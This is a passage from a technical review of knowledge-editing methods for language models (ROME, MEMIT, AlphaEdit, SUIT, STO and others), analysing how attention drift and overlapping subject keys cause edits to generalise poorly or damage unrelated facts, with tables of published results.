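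Zhang and colleagues got similar results without constraining attention, and they blame overfitting. ROME rewards the model only for producing the new object after the edit's prompt, so it finds a value that makes the new object likely almost whenever the subject appears. For instance, after an edit that made Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model also gave "Steve Jobs" as the college that the founder of Microsoft attended. On such questions, ROME raised the new object's average probability on GPT-J from 0.3% to 41%.

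Their remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), uses the unedited model, with the new fact in its prompt, as a reference. LTI chooses a value that makes the edited model's predictions, and its vector for the subject in a later layer, resemble those of the reference model. LTI recovered 53% of ROME's loss on prompts with the distracting sentence and 29% of the loss on other attributes, while generality fell by 3 points. These figures are very close to SADR's.

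Overfitting and attention drift are compatible explanations, since overfitting can lead gradient descent to a value that then does harm by causing drift. LTI may well reduce drift indirectly. But its success means that SADR's results alone don't prove that drift is the cause, because both methods replace ROME's value with a less forceful one. The test with restored weights is stronger evidence for drift, since it leaves the value unchanged.

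### Do edits work by capturing attention?

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue that excessive attention is also what makes ROME and MEMIT edits work. In their view, the edit leaves the old fact in place but draws so much attention to the new one that the model can't produce the old one.

Researchers looked for a set of weights that many edits depend on. They trained a single mask, which sets selected entries of the edited matrix to zero, on 3,000 separate ROME edits. The goal was to make the old object more probable than the new one again, while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits that were not used in training.

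| Model and method | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ROME | 10.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 15.3% | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% |

For relations absent from the training set, the mask reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama-3.2. Different edits therefore have something in common, and the old facts can still be recovered after most of them. This is consistent with the mathematics, in which an edit adds a term to the old output.

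In GPT-2 XL, the average weight change at the masked positions was only a tenth of the average over the whole matrix, so the mask doesn't simply undo the edits. The masked weights were concentrated in a few of the 1,600 output dimensions, including one that lost 75% of its weights. This would fit the mask removing a component that many edits add to the layer's output, perhaps one that attracts attention.

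The evidence for attention's role is less direct. Holmov and colleagues converted each component's output into word scores and measured how much it contributed to the object's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new object's score, compared with 0.13 to the original object's score in the unedited model. Attention's contributions rose sharply in later layers, while feed-forward contributions changed much less. The mask removed the rise in attention's contributions.

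These values are contributions, not attention weights, so a head's value can rise either because it attends more to the subject or because it reads a changed vector with the same attention weight as before. In either case, later heads would have less to pass on under the mask, because it weakens the signal at its source.

In another test, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, although more than a third still succeeded without them. A random mask of the same size would be a useful comparison, since removing any tenth of the matrix ROME edits could make editing harder.

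An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that some edits depend on attention more than others. They made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL while preventing gradient descent from accounting for the value's effect on attention weights. About half the edits worked as well on their own prompts as they had without this restriction, and their Distract Neighborhood Score rose from 16 to 40, compared with 56 before editing. In the other half, the success rate fell from 98% to 71%. Edits that were harder to make this way tended to be those for which ordinary ROME had produced more attention drift (correlation 0.75).

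Attention also contributes to new answers when the model's weights haven't changed. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how each layer's contribution to the old and new objects changed after edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. They compared ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning with simply stating the new fact in the prompt. With all four methods, attention in the middle and later layers did most to raise the new object's score. The study used only 120 edits per dataset, but it suggests that attention normally contributes a lot when a model recalls a fact, so a large contribution doesn't by itself indicate that an edit has captured attention.

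The old answer can also return through attention. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then put text about the old object before the question. In one example, they changed the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" brought back the old answer. Adding a Wikipedia summary of the old object made the model revert in 55% of cases after ROME and 73% after AlphaEdit. Xie and colleagues selected cases prone to this problem, so these rates are not typical of all edits.

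They traced the reversals to particular attention heads in later layers, which carried information about the old object to the end of the prompt. Some of that information may have come from the added text, which names the old object, so the reversals are weaker evidence than the mask is that the old fact survives in the weights. The reversals do show that attention drift towards the edited subject doesn't always outweigh the rest of the text. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) presents a method meant to make edits more robust to such text. After edits with this method, the last token's attention shifted from words related to the old object towards words related to the new one.

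### How overlap and attention combine

The edit changes each subject's vector according to how much that subject's key overlaps with the edited subject's key. Attention then determines how much of that change reaches the answer. The table applies this to an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome. The last column shows how many points ROME lowered the corresponding score by in Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J.

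| Prompt | Push at the subject in question | Push elsewhere in the text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Prado is in" | Depends on key overlap | None | 2 |
| "The Louvre is in Rome. The Prado is in" | Depends on key overlap | Full push at "Louvre" | 32 |
| "The Louvre was designed by" | Full push | None | 68 |

The first two prompts ask about the same neighbour, so its overlap with the edited subject can't explain why the second loss is so much larger. The second prompt adds a sentence that mentions the edited subject, and the last token attends to that subject's edited vector. In the third prompt, the shared key triggers the edit and attention drift amplifies its effect. The loss is larger still, probably because the edited subject is the only one in the text. In the second prompt, the model can still read the Prado's location from a vector that the edit has hardly changed.

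Attention drift may also help explain why an edit does so little damage to neighbours when the text doesn't mention the edited subject. Suppose a neighbour has an overlap of 0.2, so it receives a fifth of the push, and its score in the invented head rises in proportion, by 0.6 instead of 3. Its weight then rises only from 0.1 to 0.17, and the head passes on $0.17 \times 0.2 \approx 0.034$ of the full push to the end of the prompt. This is about a twentieth of the 0.69 passed on for the edited subject. With an overlap of 0.8, the fraction would be nearly two thirds, so this effect gives little protection to subjects whose keys almost coincide with the edited subject's key.

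## Can an edit reach every mention of its subject and no other subject?

An edit about Slovenia should also apply when a question calls it "the Republic of Slovenia". If the two names have different keys, the second gets only part of the edit's change. The edit's key therefore needs to overlap strongly with the keys for every name of its subject and weakly with the keys for every other subject. A locate-then-edit method can't adjust these two overlaps separately, because both depend on how the model's keys compare with the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$.

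### Upper and lower limits on overlap

In the Eiffel Tower example, the rephrased name "La Tour Eiffel" has an overlap of 0.44 with the edited key, and the Louvre has 0.2. Suppose that before the edit the model scores Paris 5 points above Rome for both. The edit changes the answer for "La Tour Eiffel" only if the full push exceeds $5/0.44 \approx 11.4$ points, and it leaves the Louvre's answer alone only if the push is below $5/0.2 = 25$ points, so any push between those values does both. Without whitening, the overlaps are 0.86 and 0.8, and the range shrinks to between 5.8 and 6.3 points. If another subject had a higher overlap than one of the tower's own names, and the same lead for its old answer, no push could change the answer for that name without also changing the other subject's.

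Yan and colleagues express this conflict as two bounds on the whitened similarity $\beta(k) = k^{T}C^{-1}k_*$, which is the overlap before division by the edited key's own score. For every other name of the subject, the edit needs

$$\beta(k) \;\geq\; \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\lVert (w_* - w_c)^{T}W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

and for every other subject it should satisfy

$$|\beta(k)| \;\leq\; \frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w \lVert w - w_*\rVert\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\lVert v_*\rVert}$$

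Here $w_*$ and $w_c$ are the vectors the model uses to score the new and original objects, and $W_V$ is the matrix that attention applies to the edited layer's output before passing it on. The original object outscores the new one by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit, and the new one should outscore the original by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards. The other subject's own answer outscores the new object by $\epsilon_3$.

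The bounds assume a single attention layer, leave out attention drift, and treat the output for another key as $\beta(k)\,v_*$ rather than as the old output plus a share of the push. They are therefore more useful for showing what the conflict depends on than for calculating a threshold in a real model.

Even within this simplified model, the bounds leave some cases undecided. A name must reach the lower bound to produce the new answer, but it may still fail above that bound if the push points in an unhelpful direction. Another subject is safe within the upper bound and may also be unharmed beyond it. The upper bound allows for the worst possible direction, so it is at most $\epsilon_3/(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)$ times the lower one. If the other subject's answer has the same lead as the edited subject's old answer, there is always a range of similarities in which an edit might work and might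 also do damage.

A stronger edit doesn't resolve the conflict, because the length of $v_*$ appears in both denominators, so doubling it halves both bounds. The edit then reaches more distant names but also risks changing answers about more distant subjects. Yan and colleagues found that the values ROME writes into LLaMA-2-7B are much longer than the ones they replace.

### How much a key changes with the name

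Yan and colleagues took 100 CounterFact facts and had another language model write ten alternative names for each subject, to see how far apart a subject's names are. They compared the names' keys in layer 5 of LLaMA-2. The key overlap is each similarity divided by the original key's similarity to itself.

The overlap generally fell from 1 to less than 0.4, and for some names it was no higher than for random keys. Shuffling the tokens of a name had a similar effect. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text reduced the overlap less, to between 0.2 and 0.9.

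The same paper searched for similar keys and found passages about other subjects with overlaps of very roughly 0.35 and 0.77. If those estimates are right, some other subjects get a larger share of an edit than the subject's own alternative names do, when they should get a smaller one.

In tests on 400 other facts, ROME made the new object the top answer for every original prompt, but it did so for only about 61% of rephrased names. That rate is still high, given that most of these names get less than 0.4 of the push. ROME's push is probably larger than the original prompt requires, so a fraction of it is often enough to change the answer.

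ROME succeeded on only 13% of shuffled names, but this failure is less serious. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling a name changes its meaning, and the result may even be someone else's name, as when "Henry James" becomes "James Henry".

### Training an adapter to match the names

Yan and colleagues' remedy, Robust Edit Pathway (REP), moves the keys of other names towards the edited key. It inserts a small trained network, called an adapter, just before the second matrix of the feed-forward layer:

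$$\hat{k} = k + g(k)\,f(k)$$

The function $f$ computes a change to the key, and the gate $g$ determines for each token whether to apply it. For each edit, the adapter is trained for ten steps on alternative names, shuffled names and names in longer texts. This training raises the whitened similarity between the keys of these names and $k_*$, while a second loss term keeps $k_*$ in place. The training uses only the names, not the new object.

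In early attempts, the adapter made the keys longer, which raises the similarity without improving the match. Yan and colleagues therefore divide each key by its length during training.

The table gives results, in percent, for single edits to LLaMA-2-7B. REP was trained on only half of the altered names and texts.

| Test | ROME | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 |
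| Rephrased name, seen in training | 61.0 | 88.0 |
| Rephrased name, new | 62.6 | 75.5 |
| Shuffled name, seen in training | 13.0 | 59.9 |
| Shuffled name, new | 13.7 | 28.7 |
| Long unrelated text, new | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| Related facts left intact | 96.1 | 94.6 |

The 88% is for names the adapter was trained on, so the 75.5% is a better guide to how the edit would perform on other names. Even so, the improvement supports the idea that low overlap causes these failures, because REP changes the keys without changing the edit.

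The harm to answers about other subjects varies much more between models than the LLaMA-2 results suggest. This table includes EMMET, the exact batch version of ROME from *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*. Each cell gives the percentage without and with REP.

| Model and method | New rephrased names | Related facts left intact |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MEMIT | 73.4 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
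| Mistral-7B, ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral-7B, EMMET | 73.5 → 90.2 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 74.8 → 89.7 | 90.3 → 81.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

On Qwen2, EMMET gained 19 points on new names and lost 16 on related facts, presumably because the gate also opened for other subjects. A gate can draw a more complicated boundary than a single matrix can, but it still has to identify the subject from its key. If the key of an unseen name for the edited subject is closer to another subject's key than to the edited subject's, the adapter has little basis for distinguishing that name from the other subject.

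### Is there a maximum number of edits?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May 2026, argues that perfect locality and perfect generalisation cannot be achieved together. It also argues that one can calculate how many edits a model can take before locality breaks down, and gives a figure of about 13 for Llama-2-7B.

The proof considers a matrix that stores $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $\alpha = n/d$ greater than 1. It assumes that the features' keys have length 1 and are nearly at right angles, with no dot product larger than $c/\sqrt{d}$. "Perfect generalisation" means that the edit has its full effect at its own key. The smallest weight change that achieves this also changes the output for every key that isn't at right angles to the edited one. A correction could cancel these side effects, but it would have to meet $n-1$ conditions with only $d-1$ free numbers in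 each row of the matrix. The thesis concludes that a fraction $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the other features must stay disturbed, so that the average disturbance is at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\lVert v_* - Wk_*\rVert$$

If the disturbances from successive edits of average size $\eta$ add up, they pass a tolerance $\tau$ after

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

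edits. The thesis uses $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives 12.8.

Some disturbance is indeed unavoidable, as the exact minimum for ROME's constraint also shows. The thesis's formula puts the average disturbance at about 1/110 of the intended change, which is plausible. Keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 entries, and for a typical key the exact minimum is a root-mean-square disturbance of about 1/105 of the intended change.

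The assumptions about individual keys fit real models poorly. With these numbers, no two keys could have a dot product above 0.017, yet Liu and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.5 for the two iPhones. The heavy tail of real overlaps also invalidates a step in the proof. The proof assumes that $c/\sqrt{d}$ is the largest possible dot product, then uses it as a minimum for the typical one. With a heavy tail, most overlaps can be far smaller than $c/\sqrt{d}$, so the average disturbance can be much smaller than the formula's minimum.

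The thesis also uses the wrong number of dimensions. Its figure of 4,096 is the length of the vectors in Llama-2-7B's residual stream, but the model's keys have 11,008 dimensions. An $\alpha$ of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features, and that many keys could all be at right angles to each other, so the limit of 13 doesn't follow.

The formula for $K^*$ is also inconsistent with the proof. The proof treats successive edits as independent, so the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of edits, but the formula makes the total directly proportional to the number of edits. With the square root, the same values would give a limit of about 85 edits.

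The thesis reports a close match between predicted and observed limits in four models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (4.7 edits predicted, 5 observed) to Llama-2-7B (12.8 predicted, 13 observed). But the tolerance $\tau$ was chosen to mark the point where models start to lose facts, so part of the match follows from that choice. Values of $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.15 would put the limit for Llama-2-7B between 6 and 19 edits.

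The predicted limit for MEMIT, which spreads its edits over three layers, was 38 edits. In the test, the share of 5,000 trivia facts that Llama-2-7B retained fell from 90.4% after 15 MEMIT edits to 83.7% after 25. By the thesis's 90% standard, MEMIT reached its limit at less than half the predicted number.

The theorem doesn't address alternative names, because its definition of generalisation covers only the edited key. An edit that also had to reach "the Republic of Slovenia" would need to meet more conditions.

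### Removing what all subjects have in common

If shared features in the keys spread an edit to other subjects, removing those features from the edited key should reduce the damage. SUIT, a method by Park and colleagues, removes them and also restricts the value.

To find the common features, they collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and calculated the directions in which these keys are largest overall. They took enough of these directions to cover 40% of the keys' total squared length in Llama-3-8B, and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, SUIT replaces the edited key with

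$$k' = k_* - UU^{T}k_*$$

Other subjects' keys still contain the common features, but the edit now barely responds to them.

For the value, SUIT uses the two directions that Park and colleagues looked for in each edit, $w_1$ for the new object and $w_2$ for the old one. It swaps how far the subject's vector $h$ extends along each:

$$\delta = (h\cdot w_2 - h\cdot w_1)\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

SUIT uses gradient descent to find the directions for which the swap makes the new object likely. It then computes the weight change with AlphaEdit's formula, so AlphaEdit is the natural baseline.

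The table shows the results of 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100. Specificity here is the percentage of the model's correct answers about neighbouring subjects that stayed correct after the edits, so an unedited model scores 100.

| Version | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT's key only | 96.4 | 77.9 | 74.7 |
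| SUIT's value only | 99.7 | 83.8 | 44.6 |
| SUIT's key and value | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

The new key alone accounts for all of SUIT's gain in specificity. It also lowers generality by 11 points, as one would expect if the edited key lost features it shared with its own reworded prompts. Adding the new value brings generality back with little loss of specificity. SUIT also raised specificity from 49.0 to 67.7 on GPT-J and from 43.4 to 72.3 on Qwen2.5.

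Park and colleagues examined how weight changes affect other subjects. They split each key into a common part and a specific part, then divided the squared size of the change produced by the common part by that of the whole change. For neighbouring subjects, the ratio was 68% with MEMIT, 81% with AlphaEdit and 2% with SUIT. For the edited prompts themselves, it was 28% with MEMIT and 46% with AlphaEdit. MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits therefore affect their own subjects mostly through specific features and other subjects mostly through common ones. The ratios are not exact shares, because the two parts can reinforce or partly cancel each other.

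Changing only the key more than doubled specificity, which is some of the best evidence for the shared-key explanation. Hu and colleagues found that overlaps cluster around zero, which implies that features common to all subjects contribute little to any one overlap. Both results could hold because Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits, and a feature that adds very little to each overlap could still do a lot of damage if every edit disturbs other subjects through it.

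In CounterFact, the "common" features that SUIT removes from the key still contain 28% of the variation between subjects, so removing them loses some information about which subject the edit concerns. When Park and colleagues removed more directions, specificity kept rising, but efficacy and generality eventually fell. CounterFact's reworded prompts keep the subject's usual name, so SUIT's generality score doesn't measure whether its edits reach mentions of the subject by other names.

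### Removing what edits of one template have in common

Edits can also share a sentence pattern. Yu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to LLaMA-3-8B that all followed the pattern "The capital of [country] is [city]". MEMIT succeeded on 71% of these edits in French, 64% in Chinese and 56% in an even mix of the two, compared with 86% of edits with varied patterns. The edits with a common pattern also had subjects and answers of the same type, so the pattern may not be the only cause of the lower success rates.

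Their method, ORE, is meant to reduce this interference. For each edit, it takes the model's vector at the end of a statement with the new answer and subtracts the vector for the same statement with the model's current answer. The difference, $\Delta$, is the direction in which the edit should move the model. ORE then removes the part of it that statements of the same pattern have in common:

$$\Delta_{\text{orth}} = \Delta - UU^{T}\Delta$$

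The columns of $U$ are the four main directions of variation among 2,000 statements with the same pattern but different facts. A small network learns to produce the remaining change, and a gate learns to apply it only at the subject's tokens.

This formula resembles SUIT's, but it removes a common part from the change instead of from the key. In ORE, the gate determines which subjects the edit affects. If the shared-key account is right, removing the template's component should therefore help edits coexist but do little to protect other subjects.

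The results fit this prediction. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B, ORE's specificity was 83.1, above AlphaEdit's 67.3 but below MEMIT's 88.3. In an ablation with 1,000 zsRE edits, training without the orthogonality term lowered efficacy from 95.5 to 93.3 and generality from 92.2 to 88.8. Specificity barely changed, from 29.0 to 29.2, but this is weak evidence because zsRE scores barely change even when there is damage. Repeating the ablation on CounterFact would be a better test.

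### Changing only the value

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, left the keys alone and still made edits much more specific. Their method, sparse target optimisation (STO), adds one term to the objective that MEMIT uses to choose its target vector $m$:

$$m_* = \arg\min_m \; L_{\text{MEMIT}}(m) + \lambda_1\lVert m - Wk\rVert_1$$

The new term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the change. It pushes small entries towards zero and tends to leave large ones intact, so each edit uses fewer dimensions. The rest of the method, including the formula for the weight change, is the same as in MEMIT. Like DiKE, STO does not change the key overlaps.

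After a single batch of 2,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its original top prediction for neighbouring subjects in 41.9% of cases with MEMIT and 70.0% with STO. STO's gain over MEMIT was smaller on GPT-2 XL (62.9% to 67.1%) and GPT-J (72.6% to 76.6%). Adding STO's term to AlphaEdit raised the share of unchanged predictions on Qwen2.5 from 38.2% to 71.1%.

This rules out the idea that specificity can improve only through the keys, which SUIT's ablation might otherwise suggest. Chen and colleagues explain the gain with a formula for how two edits interact. If the edits have output changes $r_a$ and $r_b$, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the vectors that MEMIT's formula derives from their keys, the weight changes are $r_au_a^{T}$ and $r_bu_b^{T}$, and their dot product, taken entry by entry, is

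$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle = (r_a\cdot r_b)\,(u_a\cdot u_b)$$

If either factor is zero, the two weight changes are at right angles. This doesn't guarantee that other facts survive, but a similar formula describes the damage to them. If another subject's key gets a share $a_i$ of each edit's change $r_i$, the squared size of its total disturbance is

$$\sum_i a_i^2\lVert r_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i a_j\,(r_i\cdot r_j)$$

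With 2,000 edits, the second sum has nearly four million terms and can easily outweigh the first. If all the shares are equal, all the changes have the same length, and each pair of changes has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the total disturbance is about 14 times as large as if the changes were at right angles. If the shares are randomly positive and negative, most of the terms in the second sum cancel.

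Damage from many edits therefore builds up fastest when the shares have the same sign and the changes point in similar directions. SUIT removes features common to all subjects, which tend to give the shares the same sign, and STO makes the changes less aligned. Both methods' gains are consistent with edits reaching other subjects through overlapping keys. But these gains are mainly in reducing accumulated damage, and neither method is likely to separate two subjects such as the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16, whose keys also share much rarer features.

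In Qwen2.5, STO cut the average size of $r_a\cdot r_b$ from 541 to 251, while the new objects remained almost as likely. Chen and colleagues argue that STO did not simply shorten every change by about a third, which would have reduced the dot products just as much without altering any directions. Their evidence is that the largest entries kept their size and only the smaller ones shrank. They also report that strengthening MEMIT's existing penalty on the overall length of the change made the results worse.

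The strength of the new term controls a trade-off between changing answers to reworded prompts and leaving answers about other subjects unchanged. The table gives the results of 2,000 CounterFact edits, in percent, with $\lambda_1$ in units of $10^{-4}$. An answer counts toward generality here only if the model generates the new object exactly.

| $\lambda_1$ | GPT-2 XL, generality | GPT-2 XL, same top prediction | Qwen2.5, generality | Qwen2.5, same top prediction |
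|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MEMIT) | 43.3 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| 6 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 78.7 |
| 9 | 46.3 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 82.8 |

The weakest penalty improved both measures in both models, so MEMIT had been causing unnecessary damage. With stronger penalties, every further gain for other subjects made the edits less likely to work on reworded prompts.
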